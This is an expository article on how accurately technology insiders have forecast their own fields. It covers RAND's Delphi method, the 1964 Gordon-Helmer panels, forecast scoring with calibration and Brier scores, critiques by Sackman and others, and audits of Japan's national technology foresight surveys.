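# How well technology insiders have forecast their own fields, from the first Delphi panels to the AI laboratories

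## What counts as an insider forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technical development will arrive, what it will cost or how far it will spread. Governments use these estimates to plan research budgets and infrastructure, and companies and investors use them to decide what to build. Many of the estimates come from people who work on the technology. They know the state of the work best, including unpublished results, but they also have the most to gain from optimism, since their funding, share price or standing may depend on it. Anyone who reads an engineer's date for a new kind of reactor, or an AI company's date for a system that can do most office work, has to consider both what the forecaster knows and what they stand to gain.

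Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, attributed the optimism of the best-informed experts in two national technology surveys partly to their involvement in the field. He also attributed it to a tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to adopt it, a mistake that experts with nothing to gain could also make. On the other hand, people who produce technical knowledge see its weak points at first hand, so they may be less sure of it than the managers and officials who rely on it from a distance. Sociologists of science call this pattern the certainty trough. Determining which effect is larger requires dated past forecasts and a fair way to score them.

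### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is someone who works on the technology they forecast. A university researcher may know one line of work in detail and little about manufacturing. A company employee sees unpublished results and the internal schedule, and often owns shares. A company leader may see less technical detail but controls budgets and launch dates, and speaks in public to investors, customers and recruits. Tichy found that top-rated experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, so a forecaster's employer is worth recording. Funders are a borderline case. A programme manager who picks projects and follows them month by month is an insider for most purposes, but a pension fund that holds some of the shares has a stake without inside knowledge.

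Everyone else who forecasts the technology is an outsider, including experts in neighbouring fields, such as an economist estimating the future price of solar panels, and generalists who forecast many subjects. Generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters. Members of the public and statistical models also count as outsiders, even a model as simple as a straight line through past prices.

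Whether someone is an insider depends on the question. A chip designer is an insider on next year's chips but not on when hospitals will use them, so expert panels tend to mix insiders and outsiders. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected forecasts for the next fifty years from 82 people, of whom 35 worked for RAND, the Californian research organisation that ran the study, and 7 more were its consultants. Some respondents volunteered answers to questions meant for other panels. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that nobody could be equally competent on every question, and that less informed guesses had somewhat diluted the best answers. The accuracy of such a panel is therefore evidence about experts in a broad sense, and weaker evidence about insiders.

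### Possible, on sale or in wide use

A forecast of "video telephones by 1975" could mean that engineers will have built a working one, that customers will be able to buy the service, or that most households will use it. The American telephone company AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and sold the service in Pittsburgh from 1970, but video calls became common only in this century. The forecast is right on the first two readings and wrong by decades on the third.

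The 1964 questionnaires mixed different kinds of forecast. One item concerned the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of correcting some hereditary defects by chemical means. Others concerned economically useful desalination of sea water and the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to change personality. If Tichy's explanation is right, insiders should do worst on wide use, which depends on prices, regulators, habits and rival products that they do not study. Their knowledge ought to help most with what is technically possible. A single score for the whole list would hide that difference.

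### How a Delphi survey runs

Much of the early record comes from Delphi surveys, in which a panel of experts answers a questionnaire anonymously in two or more rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the procedure at RAND in the early 1950s for a military problem. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, argued that written, anonymous answers and a statistical summary reduce three faults of committees: the member who talks most sways the group whether or not he is competent, much of the talk is beside the point, and members feel pressure to compromise. In a later critical review, RAND put the number of published Delphi studies in the hundreds, from the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. The method is still in use, especially in medicine, according to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting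 and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*.

OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a page from a forecasting textbook, suggests using 5 to 20 experts and two or three rounds. Gordon and Helmer ran four rounds about two months apart and received about fifteen replies per panel in each round.

In the first round, the organisers asked which inventions and breakthroughs were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, each expert spread probabilities for each item over a series of time periods. The organisers used these to work out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of having happened. The median of those years is the date by which half the panel expects the development, and the lower and upper quartiles mark off the middle half of the answers.

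Ten items already showed reasonable agreement. In the third round the organisers announced these to the panel and invited objections. They chose 17 of the others for further questioning, reworded some of them, and asked experts with unusually early or late dates to give reasons. In the last round the panel saw the majority view together with the minority's reasons, and answered again. Two items moved like this (median date first, then the range between the quartiles):

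| Item | Round two | Round three | Round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of personality-changing drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The median date in the second row moved 67 years earlier in two steps, although the panel had seen a minority argument that the research had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delays. Gordon and Helmer suspected that sharper wording had narrowed the ranges, but could not say how much of the shift in the medians it explained. The panel's membership had also changed between rounds.

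A median date marks even odds, so if a panel's forecasts are well judged, roughly half of its items should arrive after their median dates. One late arrival is therefore weak evidence of optimism, but a list on which nearly everything arrives late suggests optimism. The range between the quartiles measures disagreement among the experts and does not directly measure how unsure each one is. To measure individual uncertainty, Gordon and Helmer also asked each expert for the year by which they were 90% confident an item would arrive. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year, so an item with even odds of arriving within ten years would reach 90% in eighteen.

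RAND tested whether the rounds make answers more accurate by using factual questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, drew on about 13,000 answers from university students and found that anonymous feedback improved the group's estimate more often than not, whereas face-to-face discussion more often made it worse. But in an earlier experiment, which Dalkey described in 1967, a control group that answered the questions a second time without feedback converged about as much on most questions as the group that received feedback, and was just as accurate. Much of the effect may therefore come from thinking again. For long-range forecasts, which nobody can check when they are made, he wrote that "all we can say is that opinions do converge".

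One argument for using the median is that it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. Suppose five experts predict that a development will come in 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2020, and it comes in 2010. The median, 1990, is off by twenty years, but two of the five experts are off by more. This guarantee is modest, and it doesn't protect against an error the whole panel shares. If all five are too hopeful because they work in the same field, the median will be too early, and further rounds may only draw their answers closer together around the wrong year.

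### Optimism and overconfidence

A forecast is optimistic if the development comes later, costs more or is smaller than predicted, and cautious if the opposite happens. Overconfidence is a separate error, in which forecasters give ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for how often they are right.

An engineer in 2010 might be 90% sure that a certain battery will reach the market between 2030 and 2034. If it goes on sale in 2022, she was too cautious about the date. She is also overconfident if her 90% ranges miss more than 10% of the time. A colleague whose best guess was 2016, with a 90% range from 2012 to 2030, was too optimistic by six years, but his range included the correct year. A company choosing when to build a factory would have suffered more from her narrow range than from his early guess.

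Psychologists use "overconfidence" more loosely. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found three meanings in the research: overrating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Only the last matches the definition above, and it was the most persistent of the three. In the experiments they reviewed, people gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer, but fewer than half did. The questions were like "How long is the Nile?", so the figure does not directly apply to engineers forecasting their own field.

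Moore and Healy also warned that a common type of question does not distinguish overrating oneself from being too sure. Yes-or-no forecasts of technology have a similar problem. If a forecaster gives each of twenty breakthroughs a 90% chance and only twelve happen, the probabilities were too high, but the result does not show whether the forecaster expects too much of technology or states every opinion too strongly. Asking about setbacks, or asking for ranges of dates, can separate the two.

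### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely. If 30 of 100 possible developments happen, someone who gave each a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but had no idea which ones to expect.

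The Brier score also takes account of that second ability. Its inventor was a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, began by noting that his profession had argued for more than half a century over how to mark its forecasts. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome x, averaged over N questions:

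Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 0.2 to an event that happens pays (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. One who gave 0.6 pays (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had the event not happened, the first would have paid 0.04 and the second 0.36. Answering 0.5 to everything always costs 0.25. Some published scores add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no" and so come out twice as large.

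In the example of the 100 developments, the forecaster who gave each a 30% chance scores 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster gives a 90% chance to 20 of them, of which 18 happen, and a 15% chance to the other 80, of which 12 happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.12 because she could tell likely developments from unlikely ones.

Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 0.6 and says so has an expected penalty of 0.24. Saying 0.9 to sound decisive raises it to 0.33. The score does not show the direction of an error. Giving 0.2 to a breakthrough that happens and 0.8 to one that does not both receive a penalty of 0.64, though the first forecast is too cautious and the second too optimistic. To find a lean either way, an auditor has to compare the average probability with the share of events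 that happened.

Scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster asked only about very unlikely events can score close to zero by answering "no" each time. Comparing insiders with outsiders therefore works best when both answer the same questions, as in the contests on AI progress that began in 2022. Most older surveys recorded no usable probabilities, so auditors usually measure the realisation rate, the share of forecast developments that graders later judge to have happened. Auditors of Japan's national surveys, which began in 1971, rely on this measure.

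### What can spoil an audit

Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that we can learn little of value from past exercises. His first reason was their vague wording. Several of his examples date from 1964 and match items in Gordon and Helmer's study. One is a forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Thousands of people had access to computer networks early in that period, but billions did only long after it, so whether the forecast was right depends on what "wide" means. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to score. The level that year was about 370, so the forecast was wrong.

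Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to grade. When graders checked a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only from age 15. Muehlhauser also complained that forecasters rarely stated their confidence, that auditors had no simple baseline for comparison, and that most exercises included no plan to check the results, which left the experts little reason to be careful. These gaps matter less if the question is only whether insiders expect things too early, since answering it requires a date and an agreed outcome but not probabilities.

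"Partly realised" verdicts make it hard to agree on a forecast's outcome. If graders judge 20 of a survey's 100 developments fully realised and 45 partly realised, the realisation rate is 20% or 65%, depending on whether the partial verdicts count. A "partly realised" verdict may cover both a laboratory prototype and a product in half of all homes. The score therefore depends heavily on the graders. Judging a materials science forecast takes a materials scientist, who may belong to the profession, or even the panel, that made it, and who has some reason to be generous. Fixing the criteria in advance and adding a second, independent grader would reduce these problems.

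An auditor who averages the delay only over developments that eventually happened makes the panel look less optimistic than it was, because this leaves out the developments that never happened.

The choice of which forecasts to grade can bias the results. Muehlhauser observed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that came true, while sceptics list famous failures. Readers of either list can't tell how many forecasts the writer left out. Forecasters also select themselves. Experts who publish predictions may hold bolder views than colleagues who give theirs only when surveyed. Sotala raised this possibility for AI researchers in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, but had only one data point to support it.

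Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. When one of Gordon and Helmer's panellists raised this objection, they replied with a mathematical argument. Let f(x) be the chance of an event once someone has announced that its chance is x. If f is continuous, f(x) = x for at least one value of x, so a forecaster who allows for the announcement's effect can still give a true answer. Suppose the announcement attracts money and staff, making the real chance 0.2 plus half the announced figure. The self-consistent forecast is then 0.4. A promoter who announces 0.9 raises the real chance to 0.65, so the announced figure is too high by 0.25, although it exceeds the self-consistent forecast by 0.5. Comparing forecasts with outcomes will therefore understate the exaggeration.

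The effect is strongest where the forecaster controls the work. Gordon and Helmer attributed their space panel's remarkably close agreement on events in the next fifteen years to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. A company leader who names a launch date is likewise announcing a plan. Meeting the date may show that the leader could command enough money and people to do so, but it is much weaker evidence of foresight about technology that nobody in the company controls.

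## The first Delphi panels and the first audits, 1964 to 1977

RAND began in the late 1940s as an adviser to the US Air Force, and its work included technology forecasting, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). Its researchers once studied horse racing to learn how to combine the opinions of experts who disagree. Tipsters publish forecasts daily, and the races settle them within 24 hours. RAND wanted to merge several tipsters' forecasts into one that would beat any single tipster's. Gordon recalled the project in *The Delphi Method*, a handbook chapter he wrote more than forty years after the 1964 study. He also described the assumption behind RAND's expert panels, which was that experts are more likely than non-experts to be right about their own field, particularly when they agree.

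RAND assumed that experts would forecast better than non-experts, but testing this with long-range forecasts takes decades. By the 1970s, a few researchers had begun to check old predictions, and they found that experts had much less of an advantage than RAND had assumed.

### The 1964 panels and their forecasts

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 responded. The respondents included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, the physicist Dennis Gabor, who had invented holography, and William Pickering, who ran the laboratory that built many of NASA's space probes. Pickering was an insider on space flight, while Clarke had proposed communications satellites in 1945 but did not build them.

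Three of the six panels, on science, automation and space, gave dates for future developments. The population panel estimated birth and death rates up to 2050, and the war panel estimated the chance of another major war. The weapons panel gave dates for new weapon systems under normal funding and under a crash programme, then a final date that allowed for the chance of such a programme.

These are some of the dated forecasts, with the range between the quartiles in brackets:

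| Development | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 (1967–1970) | The Intelsat network covered the globe in 1969 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Forecasts improved steadily, so the verdict depends on the meaning of "reliable" |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station by 2000 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | None by 2000; AI models that could take on such printed questions and diagrams came in the 2020s |
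| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not achieved by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved by 2000 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | In 2000 doctors in Paris reported that gene therapy had corrected an inherited immune deficiency in infants |
| Commercial ballistic transport around the world | 2000 (1985–never) | Not achieved by 2000 |

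On average, the middle half of a panel's answers covered about as many years as there were between the survey and the median date, so an event with a median date of 2000 had a range of roughly 1988 to 2024. Fusion power still did not arrive within its range.

The space panel was close on the date of the first crewed Moon landing but too optimistic about what would follow. It placed the landing between the satellite network, expected in 1968, and the inspection of satellites by astronauts, expected in 1970. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts for 1984 included a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. By 2000, people were expected to have landed on Mars and begun making rocket propellant on the Moon. None of this happened, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972.

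The Apollo programme had money and a timetable, whereas the later projects needed governments to keep spending at a similar rate. The weapons panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapon systems, which shows how much forecast dates depended on funding. An engineer could have judged the difficulty of a lunar base correctly and still have missed the date by decades because Congress cut the budget.

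Other forecasts were too low or too late. The population panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, while the actual totals were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Its figure for 2100 was about 8 billion, which the world passed in 2022. The panel had expected much slower growth than past trends implied. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether it would have stayed so hopeful if another round had made it examine its assumptions about birth control and food supply. The science panel gave 1970 as the date for effective fertility control by a pill or another cheap, simple method, although the contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960. Gordon and Helmer also listed newspapers reproduced in the home among the possible features of 2100, but by the late 1990s anyone with a computer and a printer could produce one.

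### Attempts to score the study

In his handbook chapter, Gordon listed 13 forecasts that were "on target" and five big misses. The accurate forecasts included desalination, organ transplants, X-ray lasers and automatic translation. The misses were fusion, general immunisation, weather control, the population forecast and the Mars landing. The realisation rate would be 72% (13 of 18), but Gordon called this a cursory review, and two features of it bias it in the panels' favour.

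One problem is that the audit mostly ignores dates. The science panel expected automatic translators in the first half of the 1970s, and the automation panel expected them to produce correct grammar before 1980. Translation programs existed by then, but they became fluent enough for everyday use only in the 2010s, several decades later than forecast.

The other is Gordon's choice of items. He left out several developments that the panels had expected by 2000 but did not happen, such as ocean farms producing at least a fifth of the world's food. From the space panel's long list, he counted only the Mars landing as a miss, not the lunar base or the flights past Venus. Adding those would lower the rate considerably.

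Gordon mentioned an earlier review, by Amant in 1970, but few of the predicted dates had passed by then. In 1972 the forecaster Joseph Martino announced a comparison of early Delphi predictions, including those from the 1964 study, with outcomes. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman objected that Martino was using pooled opinion to determine the outcomes, as the panels had done to make the forecasts.

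### Wise's test of experts and non-experts

An auditor can avoid the long wait by grading old predictions. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Counting only completed developments would probably have lowered that share.

Wise found that accuracy was "at best weakly related" to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject of the prediction. The second result is more important for insiders. Wise found no advantage, for example, for a chemist over an electrical engineer in predicting new materials.

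Armstrong (1980) interpreted the study a little more favourably in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, a survey of research on expert forecasts. He gave the sample as 1,556 predictions and wrote that people with experience in the relevant field "seemed to do slightly better" than others. The two accounts agree that any advantage was small. If experts and non-experts had each made half of the predictions, and each group had been right a little under half of the time, chance alone would often produce a gap of two or three percentage points between them. Only a gap of about five points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Predictions by the same author tend to succeed or fail together, which makes small differences even harder to detect. Wise's result is therefore consistent with a modest advantage, but a sample of this size would probably have revealed a large one.

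Wise also found that predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This fits Tichy's explanation of why experts go wrong, since effects depend on prices and habits as well as engineering. But the finding covers all of Wise's forecasters, so it does not show that insiders predict effects worse than others do. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

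An earlier experiment had produced a similar result. In 1950 Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick, whose work influenced the early Delphi studies, published a test in which 26 people, from senior professionals to laymen, answered multiple-choice questions about coming social and technological events. They also tested the participants' general knowledge of science and current affairs. The better-informed half answered 56% of the short-term questions correctly and the other half 50%. Sackman calculated that the difference could be due to chance, while Armstrong described the study as showing a small but statistically significant correlation between expertise and accuracy. Either way, the difference was modest, and the better-informed half may have included few people who worked on the technologies in question.

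Armstrong concluded from studies in several fields that a little expertise improves forecasts but more adds little. In one study, trainees and qualified psychologists predicted equally well how clients would answer personality tests, and both did better than undergraduates with no training. He advised people commissioning forecasts to hire inexpensive experts who had no involvement in the matter being forecast. Most of his evidence came from finance, however, where share prices already reflect much of what experts know. An engineer with unpublished test results has information that others lack, and Armstrong acknowledged that his theory might not hold in every field.

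### Going back to the forecasters

Most of the people whose predictions Wise graded could no longer be questioned. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, a paper published by the market research association ESOMAR, Kreling (1977) went back to contributors to a 1969 Delphi survey. He asked them to review their forecasts in light of what had happened since and to judge how well the method had worked. They considered the forecasts over-optimistic, and many had become "thoroughly disillusioned" with the project. Kreling concluded that the results cast considerable doubt on the value of the original study.

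People who grade their own forecasts have reason to be lenient, so the contributors' negative verdict carries some weight. But those who disliked the project may have judged its forecasts harshly. Only about eight years had passed, so forecasts for the 1980s that looked hopeless in 1977 could still come true on time.

### Sackman's attack on Delphi

By the early 1970s Japan's government had adopted Delphi for a national survey. The US Air Force, which had paid for much of RAND's work, funded a critical review by Harold Sackman of RAND. Sackman looked at about 150 studies and judged the method by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had shown by experiment that it was valid.

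Much of Sackman's criticism concerned who sat on the panels. Organisers rarely defined what counted as an expert, and they tended to recruit people they knew or people recommended by acquaintances. The panellists might therefore share a background and an interest in promoting their field. Sackman's most striking example came from an article in *The New Yorker* about a survey to help the US government set a safety limit for asbestos dust. Every expert on its health panel except the physician Irving Selikoff had been a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or had received its support for research. Selikoff asked why anyone was collecting guesses when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already answered the question. Sackman thought anonymity made the problem worse because no panellist had to answer for a bad forecast.

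A panel's median forecast could also become more optimistic between rounds without anyone changing their mind, if sceptics dropped out. In a Canadian survey about communication services in the home, Michael Bedford of Bell Canada found that the people who dropped out had been considerably more critical of the study than those who stayed. Martino had written that half or fewer of those invited typically answered even the first questionnaire.

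Sackman thought people were too easily impressed by apparent agreement between panels. In a 1969 test, two groups of experts forecast dates for the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of about three and a half years. Martino called this a high degree of consistency. Sackman replied that it implied a margin of about seven years either way, which was poor for events expected within twenty years.

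### Would laymen have said the same?

Sackman's most damaging claim was that experts and laymen often give the same forecasts. He had asked classes of about a dozen graduate students to put the 1964 study's automation and science items in the order they expected them to happen. The median correlation between a student's order and the panel's was about 0.70, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Sackman said that the exercise was informal and that the students had several more years of hindsight. The exercise also compared only the order of events, and most people could guess that reliable weather forecasts would come before the control of gravity without being able to date either one.

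Bedford made a closer comparison. He gave a long questionnaire on home communications to 25 housewives and 26 experts and found "remarkably few differences" between their answers. The subject was wide use, and the housewives arguably had the relevant knowledge because they knew what people did at home and what they might pay for. The result is weaker evidence about forecasts of what engineers will be able to build.

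Other evidence that Sackman cited was more favourable to experts than his conclusion suggests. In a 1966 study of short-term economic forecasts, Campbell compared a more experienced group with a less experienced one. The experienced group was more accurate in 20 comparisons and less accurate in 10, with two ties. A result at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten, so Sackman counted it as marginal. That is fair, but the study was small and its result points towards an advantage for experience, so it is not evidence that experience gives no advantage.

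Sackman treated a comparison between experts and a simple statistical rule in the same way. The economist Victor Zarnowitz had examined eight sets of expert forecasts of US national output between 1953 and 1963. They missed by $10 billion on average, while a rule that repeated the previous year's increase missed by $12 billion. Sackman called the two errors effectively the same. The experts' error was a sixth smaller, which might matter to a finance ministry but is a small return on the cost of an expert forecast.

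### Judging Delphi against the alternatives

Gordon and Helmer had expected such objections in 1964. They conceded that their method was unreliable, but argued that less systematic uses of expert judgement suffered even more from the same faults. Governments would go on planning decades ahead whatever the quality of the forecasts, so the fair comparison was between Delphi and a committee or an official's private guess. Sackman explicitly left that comparison out of his report, because testing Delphi systematically against rival techniques would have been a far larger project.

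In RAND's experiments with almanac questions, anonymous feedback had worked better than face-to-face discussion. Sackman objected that looking up a city's population has almost nothing in common with predicting events decades away. Dalkey and Brown had already addressed part of this objection in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971). They gave 40 short-range prediction questions to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates, and obtained usable answers to 32. They found Delphi at least as effective on these as on almanac questions. The experiment was closer to real forecasting, but its participants were not specialists and its questions covered only the near future.

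Rowe and Wright later reviewed the research in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. The accompanying *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* noted that there were still few studies of the method's accuracy, and that these often didn't describe the conditions the groups had worked under. That made it hard to tell which parts of the procedure improved accuracy, or when Delphi was worth using.

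Some defenders of the method put less weight on accuracy. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, argues that a forecast is useful if it helps planners separate genuine uncertainty from uncertainty they could avoid. In a later chapter, Gordon valued a Delphi for the ideas it produces, including the reasons for extreme opinions, and described its results as the view of one particular group, "no more, no less". A planner can use a list of reasons why fusion might be late even if the median date is wrong. But defending the method this way means giving up the claim that first made RAND's panels attractive, that agreement among experts is a sign they are right.

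Comparing Delphi with committees also cannot show whether outsiders would have forecast better than insiders, because both methods combine the opinions of the same people.

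## Japan's national surveys and their audits, 1971 to 2023

Japan's Science and Technology Agency published its first national Delphi survey in 1971, and the government has repeated it about every five years since. In each survey, experts estimate when several hundred specific developments will happen over roughly the next thirty years. Later panels have judged which of these developments had happened. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that no other country has run such surveys without a break, so Japan has the longest audited record of expert technology forecasts.

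Japan took the Delphi method from the United States while its industry was still catching up with the West (Cuhls 2016, *Shaping the Future*). The government wanted companies and ministries to share a long-term view of where technology was going. Most other countries gave up national forecasting in the 1970s because their forecasters had not foreseen the oil shock, but Japan carried on. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992.

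### Who answers and what they forecast

The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents. They expected, for example, a worldwide booking system for transport and large hotels by 1980 and solar cell materials with an efficiency above 20% by 1984. The surveys grew to more than a thousand topics in the late 1980s and 1990s and later shrank. The twelfth has about 836 topics and covers developments up to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to respondents (2024).

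For the sixth survey, NISTEP sent a first questionnaire to 4,868 people in August 1996 and a second in December. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) reports that 3,586 people completed the second round, which covered 1,072 topics in 14 fields. About 36% of them worked for companies and 37% for universities, and 82% had jobs related to research.

Most respondents were therefore insiders somewhere in science and technology, but few specialised in any one topic. They rated their own expertise on each topic, and "high" meant considerable specialist knowledge from current work or research. On each of the first ten materials topics, 49 to 146 people answered, and between one and four of them rated their expertise "high". The others had worked on the topic in the past, worked in a neighbouring field, or had only read or heard about it.

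NISTEP also defined the terms used in its topics. "Elucidation" is a scientific explanation, "development" is a technical goal such as a first prototype, "practical use" is a first economically viable product, and "widespread use" is common use after that. These definitions remove some of the vagueness that made the 1964 forecasts hard to score. From the eighth survey, respondents gave one date for technical realisation and another for use in society. On average, they expected use in society to come 7.9 years after technical realisation, according to *Analysis of Qualitative Factors in Researchers' Forecasting Behaviour* (Otake, Kikuta and Yokota, 2005).

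The published median dates make the panels look more optimistic than they were, because NISTEP calculates them without the respondents who answered "will not be realised" or "do not know". In the sixth survey, the median date for completely paperless offices becoming widespread was 2009, although 40% of respondents thought this would never happen. If 40 people in a panel of 100 say "never", the published median is the year by which 30 of the other 60 expect the development. Half of the whole panel would be 50 of those 60, and the year by which that many expect it could be much later.

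### The audit of the first two surveys

While preparing the sixth survey, NISTEP's expert subcommittees graded each topic from the first and second surveys as realised, partially realised or unrealised as of 1996. "Partially realised" covered topics with several parts of which only some had happened, topics that met only some of their stated requirements, and topics worded so loosely that the outcome was open to interpretation.

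Of the 588 topics assessed from the first survey, 151 were fully realised, 225 partly and 212 not at all. Of the 549 assessed from the second survey, from the mid-1970s, 21% were fully realised and 63% at least partly, slightly below the first survey's 26% and 64%.

The subcommittees included topics with dates after 1996 only if they had already happened at least in part, which could have inflated the results. The effect was very small. Without the topics whose median date was after 1995, the first survey still scores 26% and 64%, and the second 22% and 63%.

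The forecasts put the topics in roughly the right order. By 1996, 86% of the first-survey topics expected by 1980 had happened at least partly, against 22% of those expected after 2000. Of the topics that at least 30% of respondents had said would never happen, 81% in the first survey and 90% in the second were still unrealised. But Sackman's graduate students had shown that getting the order roughly right does not take much expertise.

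### How much depends on "partly realised"

The first survey included 241 topics with median forecast dates up to 1985. By 1996 about 92 of them had happened fully, 94 partly and 55 not at all. The realisation rate was 38% counting only the topics that had happened fully, and 77% including those that had happened partly.

If the median dates had been well judged, about half of these topics would have happened by their own dates, and more than half by 1996, eleven years after the latest of those dates. The panel was clearly too optimistic on the strict count, but could have been about right on the generous one. A grader would have to count only 29 of the 94 partly realized topics as realized to bring the total above half.

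A stricter test uses a ratio from the 1964 panels, which put the wait for a 90% chance of an event at 1.8 times the wait for an even chance. If the Japanese respondents were about as unsure, they would have given a topic with a median date of 1985, fourteen years after the survey, a 90% chance of happening by about 1996. At least nine in ten of the 241 topics should then have happened, so even 77% is too low. This suggests that the respondents were somewhat optimistic on either count, although the ratio comes from a different panel.

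The first survey's longer-range forecasts were too early, whether or not partial realisation counts. Its 75 topics with dates from 1991 to 1995 were one to five years past those dates when the subcommittees graded them, but only 9% had happened fully and 35% at least partly. The second survey did better. Of its 239 topics for the same five years, 16% had happened fully and 54% at least partly, which is roughly what good judgement would produce if partial realisation counts.

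Nobody can calculate the average delay from these audits. When Yokoo's colleagues graded the surveys again in 2009, they did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it was often hard to say exactly when a development had happened. A topic may therefore count as realised whether it arrived two years late or twenty.

### Grading the later surveys

As part of the ninth survey, twelve panels of experts assessed the first five. The panels had 135 members in total, according to NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), and judged that around 70% of all the topics had been fully or partly realized. *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey*, by the Institute for Future Engineering, which has long worked on the surveys with NISTEP, compares the realization rates of the surveys about twenty years after each was published. The table below uses the institute's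 figures for every survey except the second, for which the institute's chart seems to give the combined share of fully and partly realized topics, 63%, as the partial share. The figures for the second survey are NISTEP's own.

| Survey | Topics | Respondents | Fully realised | Fully or partly realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 2,482 | 28% | 64% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 1,316 | 21% | 63% |
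| Third (1982) | 800 | 1,727 | 20% | 71% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16% | 71% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10% | 68% |

The share of topics fully realised fell by almost two-thirds, while the share fully or partly realised hardly changed. The topics changed between surveys, so this fall does not mean that the experts became worse forecasters. The institute classed 24% of the first survey's topics and 32% of the second's as short-term forecasts, but under 2% of the fifth's. Later surveys also had more topics about widespread use, which graders find hard to judge and often mark as partly realised.

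The first survey's rate was 28% in a 1989 grading but 26% when NISTEP's subcommittees graded it in 1996. A technology that works does not normally stop working, so either the later graders were stricter or they had added topics that had come due since 1989. The difference is small, but it is a reminder that these rates depend on graders' opinions about outcomes.

In 2022 the institute graded another 1,596 topics for NISTEP and described the work in *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2022). These were 1,065 topics from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had judged unrealised. This audit relied less on memory than the earlier ones. Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports. They then asked NISTEP's network of experts about the unclear cases, and specialists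 with experience of the surveys reviewed the verdicts. About 70% of the topics had been fully or partly realised. In August 2023 NISTEP published a report by Kurogi and Yokoo (2023), *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, on how surveyed technologies stood after twenty years.

The combined rate has thus stayed between 63% and 73% in audits made about twenty to forty years after a survey. Yokoo noticed that as time passes, partly realised topics become fully realised, but the unrealised 30% hardly shrinks. Many of those topics had proved impossible to achieve within decades, or people had stopped wanting them.

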